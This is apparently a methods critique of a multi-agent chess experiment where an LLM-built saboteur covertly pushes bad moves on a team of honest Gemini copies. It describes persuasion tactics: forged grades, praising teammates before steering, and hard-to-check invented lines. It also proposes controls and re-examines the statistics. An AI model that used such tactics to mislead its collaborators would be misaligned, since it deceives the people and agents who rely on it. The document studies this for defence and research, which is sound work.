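The saboteur consists of several calls to a language model with a program between them, so "the saboteur intends to harm the team" is convenient shorthand. The program reverses the verdict using a lookup table (good becomes bad, and so on). One call picks the move to push for, other calls write the two public messages, and the program fills in the vote.

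In the most effective later strategies, the model call that writes the first message isn't told that it is part of a sabotage. It gets the same prompt as an honest member, plus a reversed grade for the move, and writes a justification for that grade. The model is like a doctor who explains a diagnosis in good faith from a forged lab report, and the intent to sabotage lies with whoever reversed the grade.

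Le Mercier and colleagues compared this prompt with others during their search. They scored each turn by multiplying the share of honest members who voted for the pushed move by a damage grade from 0 (less than 30 centipawns lost) to 4 (400 or more). In the first two rounds, the uninformed prompt averaged 0.184, while the default prompt at the time, which told the model how to concede a point and then undermine the move, averaged 0.137. In the last round, the uninformed prompt averaged 0.199 over 708 turns and again scored higher than a prompt that gave the model an explicit role. The prompts also differed in other ways, so these comparisons are not controlled. Still, there is no sign in these results that a writer has to know about the deception to be effective.

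A saboteur that is sure its move is bad may even be less persuasive when arguing for it. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) tested agents whose prompts listed their beliefs and the strength of each. Agents arguing against their own beliefs were less persuasive the stronger those beliefs were. If saboteurs have the same trouble, reversing the move's grade before the model starts writing would avoid it.

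The later stages look more like deception. The call that picks the pushed move is meant to find a weak one, and the call that writes the second message follows a recipe for steering the others, for example by praising a teammate's analysis, amplifying a doubt about the leading move and then turning to the pushed move. A supporter of the deception view can also reply that it makes no difference to the honest members which component has which information, because the system as a whole has an honest analysis, hides it and publishes the reverse.

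That reply is right as a description, but it changes what the deception view predicts. According to that view, the saboteur is dangerous because of what it knows about its moves. If a writer without that knowledge does just as well, an honest member with a corrupted source of information could do much of the same harm. A team would then need protection from bad inputs as well as bad members.

### A series of replacement members

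A better comparison would change the weak player into the saboteur in small steps. The series below is a new proposal that nobody has run as a whole. Each player in the series takes the fourth seat in an otherwise unchanged Ghent team.

| | Member in the fourth seat | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | (The team loses one competent member) |
| 2 | A silent voter that picks at random | A vote that ignores the position |
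| 3 | A random voter that gives reasons | Weak arguments |
| 4 | A weak model | Its own choice of moves |
| 5 | A strong model that believes false grades | Competent arguments, in good faith |
| 6 | A strong model that pushes the saboteur's moves | Knowledge that the moves are bad |
| 7 | The full saboteur | Tuned persuasion |

Write $C_k$ for what member $k$ costs the team, in centipawns, compared with the plain team. The sabotage gap is then

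$$C_7 - C_4 = (C_5 - C_4) + (C_6 - C_5) + (C_7 - C_6)$$

The Ghent experiment measured only the left side of the equation, which was 207 for the first saboteur, and not the three terms on the right. The first term is the effect of arguing well for bad moves, the second is the effect of knowing that they are bad, and the third is the effect of tuning the persuasion. Supporters of the argument view expect most of the gap to come from the first term, while supporters of the deception view expect it to come from the other two. Supporters of the argument view could also claim the third term, since tuning may simply produce better arguments, so the second term is the cleanest test between the two views.

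*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separated unwillingness from inability by automating one side of a collaboration at a time. It studied agents that needed pieces of information from one another to finish their tasks. In one version, a program sent all the necessary requests, so any remaining shortfall came from agents that withheld, delayed or altered what they had. In another, the program answered every request truthfully, so any shortfall came from agents that asked or submitted badly.

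When the fourth seat is empty, one of the four candidates has no analyst. That candidate should still have no analyst when the silent voter takes the seat, so that the extra vote is the only change. (In some later Ghent games, a small language model trained to detect saboteurs removed a suspected member, and the team continued with three.) For the random voter that gives reasons, the program should draw the move and Grok should write the reasons for it. In row 4, Grok picks its own moves. It may do better than the random voter because it can learn from its teammates, or worse because it falls for moves that also tempt them.

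The fifth member, Gemini, is the most informative. It has the same task as its honest teammates, but it also receives a set of grades that it treats as reliable. The grades are false and give the top score to the move the saboteur pushes for. This member's goal is for the team to win, and it can argue competently about chess.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested honest but misled members in this way, though not in chess. Three agents discussed questions of common sense, fact and morality. Before the discussion, zero to three of them read a false passage that supported a wrong answer. None of the agents had instructions to deceive. With one misled agent, discussion did no better than a majority vote among three separate answers, one from a model that had read the same passage.

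Becker and colleagues also found that the misled agent disagreed with a given teammate in 50% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent, which had read nothing. But uninformed agents were no more likely to switch to a dissenting teammate's answer when that teammate had been misled than when it was also uninformed, partly because uninformed dissenters are usually right. The misled agent did its damage by dissenting more often. If chess teams work the same way, the number of bad recommendations will explain more of the sabotage gap than any skill in deceiving.

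The chess version should also include a Gemini that gets true grades, as a control for the fifth member, because receiving grades could make a model more assertive even if the grades are correct. Becker and colleagues controlled for this kind of effect by giving some agents a true passage on the question, an irrelevant one, or filler of the same length. In single agents, irrelevant passages and filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception, whereas false passages lowered it by 12 to 43.

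For the sixth member, the program gives Gemini the saboteur's move, says that the move is weak, and asks Gemini to argue plainly for it. The sixth member should otherwise match the fifth, including in whether it may argue against the best move. If it doesn't, the comparison would have the same weakness as the Mixture-of-Agents experiment by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, in which the deceptive member argued against the right answer and the sincere one didn't.

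The vote is another difference to control for, because the saboteur's vote is fixed while the fifth member can still change its mind. No member sees the votes before casting its own, so the researchers can count each turn twice without replaying it, once with the fifth member's actual vote and once as if it had stuck to its move.

### One turn through the series

Suppose the four candidate moves lose 0, 30, 150 and 500 centipawns. Aria and Bastien rank the best move first and the one that loses 150 second, while Clara ranks those two the other way around. The replacement takes Dmitri's place.

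With nobody there, the best move wins by two votes to one, and the team loses nothing.

A silent random voter backs Clara's move a quarter of the time, which ties the vote at two each. Second votes then decide. Clara's move has second votes from both Aria and Bastien, while theirs has only Clara's. Clara's move therefore wins 5/6 of these ties, losing only if the random voter's second vote ties the count again and the final random draw goes against it. On average, the silent voter loses the team 1/4 × 5/6 × 150 ≈ 31 centipawns on this turn.

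If the random voter also gives reasons, the harm can go up or down. A decent argument for Clara's move might persuade Bastien, but a silly one might put Clara off. Grok, choosing for itself, can see that two teammates favor the best move. If it joins them every time, the harm falls to zero.

The misled Gemini always votes for Clara's move because it grades that move highest. If its second choice is the 30-centipawn move and nobody changes sides, the first votes are always tied, Clara's move always wins on second votes, and the loss rises to 150 centipawns.

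This jump occurs because the fourth vote now backs Clara's move on every turn instead of one turn in four, not because Gemini argues better. A silent voter that always backed Clara's move would also produce a loss of 150. The series therefore needs a second silent voter that votes for the saboteur's moves instead of random ones.

This position also can't be used to compare the last three members, because the misled Gemini already causes the full loss and the other two can hardly add to it. To compare them, we need positions in which Aria, Bastien and Clara all favor the best move before they hear from the fourth seat. One vote cannot change the result in those positions, so any loss has to come from persuasion.

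In an invented example, the team plays such a position 100 times with each member. It chooses the move that loses 150 centipawns 4 times with the misled Gemini, 6 times with the Gemini that knows the move is bad, and 16 times with the full saboteur. The average losses are 6, 9 and 24 centipawns. Knowledge then accounts for 3 of the 18 centipawns between the misled Gemini and the saboteur, and tuned persuasion for the other 15. Such results would be evidence against the idea that knowing deception does the harm, even though the average loss is four times as large with the saboteur as with the misled Gemini.

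### Keeping the comparison fair

The series works only if the members recommend bad moves equally often and the moves are equally bad. The simplest way to do this is to run the saboteur first on a fixed set of positions, record which move it recommends in each, and give the same moves to the second silent voter and to the fifth and sixth members. Asking a model to make a certain number of mistakes does not guarantee that it will, so Huang and colleagues had a program insert the errors.

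Huang and colleagues separately varied the share of a member's messages that contain errors and the amount of error in each of those messages. In programming tasks, raising the share did more harm than raising the amount per message. Matching a saboteur and a weak player on total loss is therefore not enough. Ten recommendations that lose 50 centipawns each lose as much in total as one that loses 500, but the team is likely to reject the single terrible move and might accept several of the others.

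The weak model is the only member that researchers cannot tell which moves to recommend, because it is included to choose its own. They could compare it with the others only in positions where it happens to recommend the same move as the saboteur. Those will tend to be positions with a tempting mistake, so the other members' results have to come from the same positions.

Another option is to weaken the saboteur. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) did this in a game where agents gain most if all of them cooperate. Its standard adversary always announced that it would cooperate and then never did, but a softer version defected only half the time. A chess saboteur could sabotage a quarter, half or all of its turns and play honestly on the rest. This would show how the harm grows with the number of bad recommendations, and researchers could then compare the harm from the weak model with the harm from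 a saboteur that errs equally often.

Shared openings make two teams' games comparable only until the teams choose different moves. After that, they face different positions, and a team that is already losing has different problems to solve. In the games with the evolved saboteur, each of the 20 openings also comes with its own attack strategy, so a bad result in one game could be due to the opening or the strategy. A fixed set of positions avoids both problems because every member faces the same decisions. Full games are still necessary afterwards to see how the damage adds up over 20 turns.

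Blinding requires that the honest members have no clue to who sits in the fourth seat except the quality of its messages. Message length is currently another clue, because the saboteur's second message averaged 121 to 138 words in the later rounds of the search, compared with about 110 for honest members. Grok may also have a recognizable style, and Gemini might trust text that sounds like its own.

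One remedy is to have a single model rewrite every member's messages to a common length and style. Becker and colleagues had another model paraphrase their false passages to check for this kind of same-model effect. In chess, the rewriting model might correct Grok's mistakes, so somebody would have to compare the versions. Human judges need blinding as well. Le Mercier, who has a chess rating of 2300, checked the Ghent results himself, including how plausible the saboteur's arguments were. An outside player who didn't know which member wrote what would be a safer judge of the arguments' plausibility.

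In the main Ghent games, the saboteur and the weak player both change seats every turn. This does not bias the comparison between them, and it evens out any effect of names or speaking order, but it prevents members from building reputations. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* picks its adversary at random and keeps it for all five rounds of a trial, which is closer to how a real team works. Le Mercier and colleagues kept the saboteur in one seat in some later games, but all of those games also used a detector, so they don't show how a permanent saboteur affects an undefended team.

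The series should therefore run twice, once with players changing seats every turn and once with permanent seats and a visible record of earlier turns. The second version might narrow the gap between the weak model and the saboteur if teammates learn to ignore anyone whose advice keeps failing. It might widen the gap if the saboteur gives good advice for a while to earn their trust.

The order of the steps also affects the answer. Competent arguments may matter only when the moves are tempting, and tuned persuasion may work only for a model that can already argue well. In that case, the size of each term depends on the steps before it, and a researcher would have to test some of the features in other combinations, such as giving tuned persuasion to the sincerely misled member. The experiment would be fairly cheap. The Ghent dataset of 484 games cost about $1,100 in model calls, so 100 games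 for each of the seven members would cost about $1,600.

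## Does the harm travel through votes or through arguments?

A saboteur casts one of the team's four votes and writes messages that may change the other three. A silent member that always voted for bad moves would also do harm, so before we attribute the damage to the saboteur's arguments, we need to know how much its vote could do alone.

### What one vote can do

Suppose the team chooses between a right move and a wrong one. Each honest member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and a coin flip breaks ties.

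| Team | Chance of choosing the right move |
|---|---|
| Three honest members | 89.6% |
| Four honest members | 89.6% |
| Three honest members and a random voter | 82.4% |
| Three honest members and an always-wrong voter | 70.4% |

All three honest members are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time. An always-wrong fourth voter can't change the result when all three are right, but it turns every two-to-one win into a tie, and the team loses half of those ties. The team is then right 51.2 + 19.2 = 70.4% of the time. A random voter causes these ties half as often, and it occasionally turns a loss into a tie by voting with the only member who is right. A fourth honest member makes no difference, because it turns losses into ties as often as it turns wins into ties.

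The always-wrong voter costs the team 19.2 percentage points and the random voter 7.2, a ratio of 2.7. In the Ghent games the ratio was 2.9 (314 centipawns to 107). If honest members are right with probability $p$, the ratio in the example is

$$\frac{2p}{2p-1}$$

which is 3.5 at 70% accuracy, 2.25 at 90%, and never less than 2. So a threefold difference in harm could arise between two members that never say a word, as long as one votes at random and the other is reliably wrong.

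This arithmetic comes from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. A majority of five honest members from the example would be right 94% of the time.

The theorem depends heavily on members voting independently. If the three honest members always voted alike, they would be right 80% of the time with or without a saboteur, since one vote cannot overturn three. The Ghent team is close to this. In the games with the first saboteur, all three honest members recommended the same move before the vote on 86.7% of turns, compared with 52% for the independent members in the example. A single vote can rarely decide the move in such a team, so the similarity between 2.7 and 2.9 is probably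 a coincidence.

Computer scientists call a fault *Byzantine* if the faulty component may behave in any way, including maliciously. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack a city. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, so the loyal generals act on different information. Without signed messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal. A group with one traitor therefore needs at least four members, which is the size of the Ghent team.

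A Ghent saboteur cannot tell different teammates different things, because every member reads every message. A program counts the votes and plays a single move, so the honest members may choose badly but can't carry out different decisions. To do harm, the saboteur has to outvote its teammates or mislead them all with the same text.

### How often honest members backed the pushed move

Le Mercier and colleagues pooled 4,644 saboteur turns from the runs in which they tuned the saboteur, and counted how many honest members gave their first vote to the pushed move. The table's last column shows the counts expected if the three members voted independently, each backing the pushed move at the observed average rate of 28%.

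| Honest votes for the pushed move | Turns observed | Turns expected if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,193 | 1,736 |
| One | 185 | 2,022 |
| Two | 87 | 785 |
| All three | 1,179 | 102 |

Nearly always, either all three honest members voted for the pushed move or none did. A turn on which all three voted for it is a *capture*, and captures made up a quarter of the total.

These counts also show how much the saboteur's own vote contributed. A pushed move with two or three honest votes has a majority of the honest members and wins without the saboteur. With one honest vote it needs the saboteur's as well, which usually produces a tie at two votes each. The team played the pushed move on 170 of the 185 turns of this type. Adding up, the team adopted 170 + 87 + 1,179 = 1,436 pushed moves, and 1,266 of them, or 88%, would have won without the saboteur's vote. (This leaves out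 any turns on which the four members voted for four different moves.)

The remaining 12% depended on the rule for ties. With a coin toss, the saboteur would have won about half of them, but under the Ghent rule it won nearly all, because honest members who preferred another move usually put the pushed move second. On the 185 turns with one honest supporter, 362 of the 555 honest second votes went to the pushed move. If a member's second vote has to differ from its first, only 370 of the 555 could have gone to that move, which makes the share 98%.

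In the main games, the team adopted 15.2% of the bad moves the first saboteur pushed for (54 moves) and 19.7% of those the evolved saboteur pushed for (67 moves), or about three per game in each case. The rate in the pooled tuning runs was higher, at 31%, partly because it includes turns on which the saboteur pushed for the best move by mistake and its teammates agreed.

### Why the votes move together

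All the honest members are copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and receive the same board, candidate moves and messages, so if one favors a bad move, the others probably will too. When they share a weakness, a second or third copy adds little to the team's judgment.

Le Mercier and colleagues propose that a threshold, rather than the shared model, explains the all-or-nothing pattern. On their account, an argument strong enough to convince one member convinces all three, and once two have committed, the third follows. They note that members write their first analyses separately and read their teammates' messages in different orders, and argue that these random differences would spread support for the pushed move more evenly if similarity were the only cause.

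The pattern could arise without such a threshold. Pushed moves differ in quality, and similar judges will all accept a good move and reject a terrible one, even if they never influence each other. In the plain team, which had no saboteur, all four members recommended the same move on 84.7% of turns before any vote.

Copies of one model can also agree on a terrible move. In two sets of games without saboteurs, added later to the experiment, honest members received reports from an automated detector just before they voted. They played 17 moves from the worst of the four grades. A majority had recommended 16 of these before the reports arrived, ten of them unanimously. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute such blunders to false beliefs about the board, for example that a knight check wins the queen. A saboteur who happened to argue for one of these moves would have seemed very persuasive.

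Discussion may strengthen this tendency to agree without improving the decisions. *Debate or Vote* (2025) presents a mathematical model of honest debate in which each member updates its confidence in the right answer by counting its peers' answers. Under the model's assumptions, this confidence is a *martingale*, which means that individual members can gain or lose confidence, but its expected value stays the same from one round to the next, and the final vote produces nearly all of the group's advantage. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) adds that such debate can still change how strongly the members' answers are correlated.

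The result requires each member's confidence to equal the average confidence of the peers it hears from, and a saboteur breaks this condition. Suppose three honest members are each 80% confident in the right answer and the fourth always backs the wrong answer. Each honest member then hears an average confidence of (80 + 80 + 0) / 3 ≈ 53%. Members who average in what they hear will therefore lose confidence, even if the saboteur gives no reasons. So besides its vote and its arguments, a saboteur's stated preference may also do harm, if teammates give it weight while ignoring the reasoning behind it.

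In practice, honest debate sometimes improves on voting. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found little gain over voting with the small model Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B. Nobody has measured what debate adds in the Ghent team. The plain team finished well ahead of a single Gemini and made none of Gemini's blunders, but it chose the engine's top move slightly less often (69% of turns, against 71% for Gemini alone). A vote among four copies that didn't discuss their moves might have removed the blunders just as well.

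### When everyone agrees

Agreement normally suggests an easy decision, and the plain team lost an average of 19.4 centipawns on turns with a unanimous vote and 34.9 on the others. With a saboteur, the order reversed, to 80.2 centipawns on unanimous turns and 21.3 on the rest. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that consensus becomes a sign that the saboteur has persuaded its teammates. In one of their examples, the saboteur invented a series of exchanges that would leave a pawn weak in the endgame, and all four members voted for a queen move that lost 600 centipawns.

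Part of this reversal comes from how votes are counted. The saboteur's vote is fixed, so a 4–0 vote in its games is by definition a capture. When the three honest members agree on the best move and the saboteur dissents, the vote is 3–1 and the turn counts as divided. Adding a saboteur therefore moves many easy, well-played turns from the unanimous group to the divided one. A fairer comparison would group turns only by whether the honest members agree.

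Nearly all the extra loss on the first saboteur's team came on unanimous turns, when the saboteur's vote was not needed. This is hard to explain if the harm comes mainly through votes. The team lost 33.9 centipawns per turn overall, compared with 20.7 for the plain team. It lost an average of 80.2 on unanimous turns and 21.3 on the others, so about 21% of turns, or 85 of 399, must have been unanimous to give the overall average. On the other 314 turns, the team's average loss was almost the same as the plain team's.

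It doesn't follow that the saboteur persuaded its teammates on those turns. It may simply have pushed a move they already liked.

### Persuasion or coincidence

Most captures did little harm. Le Mercier and colleagues graded the damage in 634 of them and found that 86.4% lost less than 30 centipawns. Honest members might have chosen many of these moves anyway, since Gemini also plays slightly inferior moves when nobody is misleading it. The researchers did not give the same positions to a team without a saboteur, so we don't know how often that would have happened.

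The large average loss on unanimous turns must then come from a few very bad moves. If the main games had the same share of harmless captures, and each lost the full 30 centipawns, the other 13.6% (only about a dozen turns in 20 games) would still have to lose about 400 each to bring the average to 80.2.

The plain team's record gives a rough estimate of the missing baseline. That team played something other than the best move on 31% of its turns, and all but one of those moves were graded decent or mediocre. A saboteur with no influence that picked the decent or mediocre candidate at random would match the team's choice on about half of those turns. The team would then appear to adopt about 15% of the moves the saboteur pushed, which is close to the first saboteur's actual rate of 15.2%.

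This estimate could be too low, because the real saboteur looks for a move it can plausibly defend and so should match its teammates' mistakes more often than a random guesser. It could also be too high, because the saboteur probably pushes the best move by accident mostly in confusing positions, so more of its bad pushes would come in easier positions, where its teammates make fewer mistakes. The evolved saboteur's 19.7% is about five percentage points above the estimate, or roughly 16 extra moves in 20 games.

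The order of the messages provides another test. Honest members make their recommendations before reading the saboteur's closing argument, so this argument and the saboteur's vote can only affect what happens afterwards.

| | Plain team | First saboteur | Evolved saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest majority recommends the best move | 67.8% | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Team plays the best move | 69.1% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
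| Final move differs from the honest majority's recommendation | 2.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Average loss per turn, in centipawns | 20.7 | 33.9 | 39.9 |

The final vote differed from what most honest members had already recommended on only about 13 turns with the first saboteur and 14 with the evolved one. The team adopted 54 bad moves that the first saboteur pushed for and 67 that the evolved one did. Even if all of the changes favored the saboteur, most honest members already supported at least 41 of the 54 moves and 53 of the 67. The closing argument and the vote together can therefore account for at most about a quarter of the adopted moves.

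In one game with a late version of the saboteur, all three honest members voted for a rook move that lost 351 centipawns. The saboteur's message opened by agreeing with Dmitri, an honest member, that the move was the most active defense. If Dmitri had praised the move in his first analysis, he may have done more than the saboteur to persuade the others.

The remaining possible source of harm is the saboteur's first message, the false verdict on its assigned candidate. This could do more harm than the closing argument because it arrives before the recommendations and no other member has analysed that candidate. Honest majorities recommended the best move five points less often with the evolved saboteur than in the plain team, which fits this idea, but the rate hardly changed with the first saboteur. The paper is also inconsistent about which candidates the saboteur can receive. It describes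 a rule that allows only the best or the decent candidate, but says elsewhere that both saboteurs could receive any candidate in the main games in which the team had no warning about saboteurs.

Honest members corrected many of these false verdicts in the same discussion that spread them. With the first saboteur, the team switched away from the first phase's top-rated move on 38.1% of turns, compared with 22.9% in the plain team, and 85.5% of these switches were improvements. The team lost an average of 22.6 centipawns on turns when it switched and 37.1 on turns when it didn't.

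There is also some direct evidence that the saboteur's words had an effect, since its success varied with the type of argument. On the researchers' score, which combines votes won and damage done, arguments about pawn structure averaged 0.214 over 675 turns, while arguments about exchanges of pieces averaged 0.033 over 30. Invented lines several moves long scored 0.198, and claims about particular squares 0.113. Le Mercier and colleagues explain that members can check an exchange on the board at once, but don't have enough thinking available to refute a long line or a claim about a distant weakness. Over four rounds of tuning, the share of honest members' votes that went to the moves the saboteur pushed rose from 25% to 35%.

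If the messages had no effect, their content should not matter. However, the tuning program did not assign arguments at random. It reused the ones that had scored well, and each was used in different positions to support different moves. A saboteur may choose a pawn-structure argument when the move is only slightly worse, and such moves win votes more easily. Part of the rise from 25% to 35% could also come from better choices of move.

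### A team that votes without talking

The cleanest way to separate the effect of votes from that of arguments is to run the same team without discussion. Each member would judge all four candidates itself, instead of relying on teammates to analyse three of them, and then cast its two votes. The saboteur would still vote for its pushed move.

Silence also takes away whatever the honest members gain from discussion, so the silent saboteur's team needs a silent plain team for comparison. Write $P$ for the final score of the plain team and $S$ for that of the team with a saboteur. The harm that travels through messages is then

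$$(P_{\text{talk}} - S_{\text{talk}}) - (P_{\text{silent}} - S_{\text{silent}})$$

The first bracket is 314 centipawns in the Ghent medians. As a hypothetical example, if the silent saboteur lowered the median by 60 centipawns, votes would account for those 60 and messages for the other 254. If it lowered the median by 300, messages would account for only 14.

Silent games with the weak player would show whether the sabotage gap depends on talk. Since Gemini's copies agree so often, a single opposing vote should do little damage, whether it comes from a saboteur or a weak player. A large gap in silent games would mean that the votes themselves matter, perhaps because a few divided turns decide games.

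*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made a related comparison on multiple-choice questions. Three copies of a model answered separately and then debated, and a majority vote decided the answer. One copy was told to defend a given wrong answer throughout. Its vote counted from the start, so any later change in the majority's accuracy had to come from the exchange of messages. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate on all four tests, and agreement with the saboteur rose. With GPT-4o, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and agreement with the saboteur fell on every test.

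The saboteur's arguments thus did far less harm to a more capable model, even though the saboteur was a copy of that model. A false claim about a chess position can take more effort to check than a false answer in a quiz, so Gemini 3.1 Pro might not resist such arguments, despite being much newer than GPT-4o.

The Ghent researchers could get part of this evidence without playing new games. Their logs contain each member's votes, so they can recount every turn without the saboteur's vote. They could also ask the honest members to vote again from the saved positions with the saboteur's closing message removed, which would take three model calls per turn. Removing its first message as well would take six, because the honest members would have to make new recommendations before voting.

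## Is the measured gap larger than chance?

The sabotage gap of 207 centipawns comes from 20 games with each kind of team. Two equally good teams would also have different medians after 20 games, because language models choose their words partly at random and the weakened Stockfish makes mistakes at unpredictable moments. The gap needs an explanation other than chance only if chance would rarely produce one as large.

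Final scores vary widely from game to game. In the 20 games that Gemini 3.1 Pro played alone, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 576 centipawns. The average of 20 such games has a standard error of 576/√20 ≈ 129 centipawns, which is how far chance typically moves it. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's true average therefore extends about 270 centipawns on either side of the measured average, which is larger than the sabotage gap.

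*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a sample from a larger population of possible questions, so every score is an estimate with a margin of error. The 20 openings in the Ghent games are also a sample, and a different 20 would have given different scores.

### A joint test on four statistics

Le Mercier and colleagues did check for luck. They computed four statistics for every game, then compared each kind of team with the plain team on all four at once. Their measure, *Hotelling's T-squared*, extends a familiar test. With a single statistic, a researcher divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, and a large result is hard to put down to luck. With several statistics and $n$ games per team, the usual formula is

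$$T^2 = \frac{n}{2}\, d^{\top} S^{-1} d$$

Here $d$ is the list of differences between the two teams' averages, and $S$ describes how much each statistic varies between games and how closely the statistics move together. Dividing by $S$ prevents double counting when two statistics almost always rise and fall together, since a difference in both is then only slightly stronger evidence than a difference in one.

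To find out how large $T^2$ gets by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels. This means pooling the 40 games of two teams, splitting them at random into two sets of 20 and computing $T^2$ again. If the kind of team made no difference, the real split would be like any other random split. The *p-value* is the share of splits with a $T^2$ at least as large as the real split's. There are about 138 billion possible splits, so a program tries a random sample of them.

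The weak player's games had a $T^2$ of 8.5 and a p-value of 0.119. The first saboteur's had a $T^2$ of 27.0 and a p-value below 0.001. A result is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so only the saboteur's team differed significantly from the plain team. With four statistics and 20 games per team, $T^2$ would average about 4.6 by chance alone and exceed 11.5 one time in 20.

The paper's text lists four statistics, but a table caption mentions six. The published p-values are consistent with a test that uses four. By the textbook formula, a $T^2$ of 8.5 gives a p-value of 0.12 with four statistics and 0.32 with six.

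The first saboteur's games therefore almost certainly differed from the plain team's in some way, but not necessarily in the quality of the chess. One of the four statistics is how long the members think when they vote. Honest members might think longer after reading a message they disagree with and still choose the same move. The program also fills in the saboteur's vote, so if the statistic averages over all four seats, it drops even when the honest members think as much as usual. The weak player never reasons before it answers, so its seat would lower the average too, and a seat that does no thinking therefore wouldn't by itself explain why only the saboteur's games stood out. $T^2$ also doesn't indicate the direction of a difference, so a team that thought longer and played better would get a large value as well.

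Le Mercier and colleagues also tested whether four Geminis play better than one, using a test that concerns only the chess. They paired each of the plain team's games with the solo game from the same opening and compared the average centipawn loss per move, which was 20.6 for the team and 31.5 for Gemini alone. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the 20 differences by size, then separately adds up the ranks of the pairs in which the team had the lower loss and of those in which Gemini alone did. If neither played better, each sum should be about 105. The smaller sum was 48, with a p-value of 0.033. The same test could compare the saboteur with the weak player.

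### Means instead of medians

The threefold difference in harm comes from median final scores. The paper also gives the means, and they tell a somewhat different story.

| Fourth member | Median | Mean | Cost by median | Cost by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent (plain team) | +198 | +270.7 | | |
| Weak player | +91 | +86.7 | 107 | 184 |
| First saboteur | −116 | −89.9 | 314 | 361 |
| Evolved saboteur | −284.5 | −58.9 | 483 | 330 |

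When harm is measured by the mean instead of the median, the first saboteur does about twice as much harm as the weak player rather than three times as much, and its sabotage gap shrinks from 207 to 177 centipawns. The evolved saboteur's gap shrinks much more, from 376 to 146. The evolved saboteur is clearly more harmful than the first by the median, but slightly less harmful by the mean.

The two measures can disagree because the median of 20 games is the average of the tenth and eleventh scores, however extreme the best and worst scores are. Suppose that over five games one team scores −400, −350, −300, +100 and +900, and another scores −600, −200, −100, 0 and +300. The first team has the lower median (−300 against −100) but the higher mean (−10 against −120), because one big win offsets most of its three moderate losses. The evolved saboteur's team probably had a similar pattern, since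 its mean is 226 centipawns above its median. Each of its games used a different attack strategy, so some strategies may have worked well while others failed.

Neither the mean nor the median is the single correct measure. The mean reflects every game and suits someone who cares about total results, but it gives a lot of weight to how decisively a team wins. By the Lichess formula, a team at +700 has a 93% chance of winning and a team at +1,000 has 98%, so the extra 300 centipawns make little difference to the result. The median avoids this problem but can jump when a single game near the middle changes. For scores that follow a bell curve, its standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's. Converting each final score into a winning chance before averaging would largely avoid both problems.

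The disagreement makes it doubtful that tuning produced a more harmful saboteur. Other evidence is mixed too. The team did lose more per turn with the evolved saboteur than with the first. In the second round of tuning, a search program tried ten strategies and used the results to choose more. The later strategies won an average of 0.93 honest votes per turn, out of three, compared with 0.70 for the first ten, a significant difference (p = 0.015). The score that also accounts for damage did not differ significantly (p = 0.856). Le Mercier and colleagues explain that this score is close to zero on most turns, which makes it poor at detecting improvement. It is equally possible that the search found strategies that won votes for moves that did little harm.

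### A cost that missed significance

The weak player's p-value of 0.119 means only that luck could have produced the difference. A real difference can easily miss significance when there are few games, so the result doesn't show that an honest but incompetent member does no harm, or therefore that all the harm a saboteur does comes from sabotage.

How easily chance could produce the gap depends on the spread of the scores. The calculation here assumes a standard deviation of 500 centipawns per game, between Gemini's 576 and the 357 of Grok's reasoning version against the same opponent. The difference between the means of two sets of 20 games then has a standard error of 500 × √(2/20) ≈ 158. If a weak player really lowered its team's final score by an average of 184 centipawns, a test on that score would be significant in only about one experiment in five.

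A researcher who wants to show that the weak player does no harm has to use an *equivalence test*, which requires a threshold for how large a difference would matter. Le Mercier and colleagues already treat 100 centipawns as the smallest meaningful change. The null hypothesis is then that the weak player changes the score by at least 100 centipawns in either direction, whereas the usual null hypothesis is that there is no difference. The researcher computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the teams equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −100 and +100.

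The weak player would fail this test. Its measured harm is outside the range, at 107 centipawns by the median and 184 by the mean. Even a measured harm of zero would have failed, because with 20 games per team and a spread of 500 centipawns, the interval extends about 267 centipawns to either side. An experiment would need about 430 games per team to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true harm were zero. The best current estimate is therefore that a weak player does meaningful harm, but how much is very uncertain.

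### The comparison nobody ran

The fact that one result was significant and the other was not also doesn't show that the saboteur is worse than the weak player, because each p-value comes from a separate comparison with the plain team. The sabotage gap is the difference between the saboteur and the weak player, which Le Mercier and colleagues never tested directly. Subtracting one $T^2$ from the other doesn't measure this gap, because the two teams may differ from the plain team on different statistics.

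The rough calculation in this table shows how the pattern can arise. It applies an ordinary test to the mean final scores, again assuming a spread of 500 centipawns.

| Comparison | Difference | Difference ÷ standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain team and first saboteur | 361 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| Plain team and weak player | 184 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Weak player and first saboteur | 177 | 1.1 | 0.27 |

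If the saboteur and the weak player were equally harmful, chance would still produce a gap of 177 centipawns or more between them in about a quarter of experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −143 to +497, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one more than twice as large as the estimate. The saboteur differs significantly from the plain team and the weak player does not, but the weak player falls roughly halfway between the plain team and the saboteur, and 20 games are too few to distinguish it from either.

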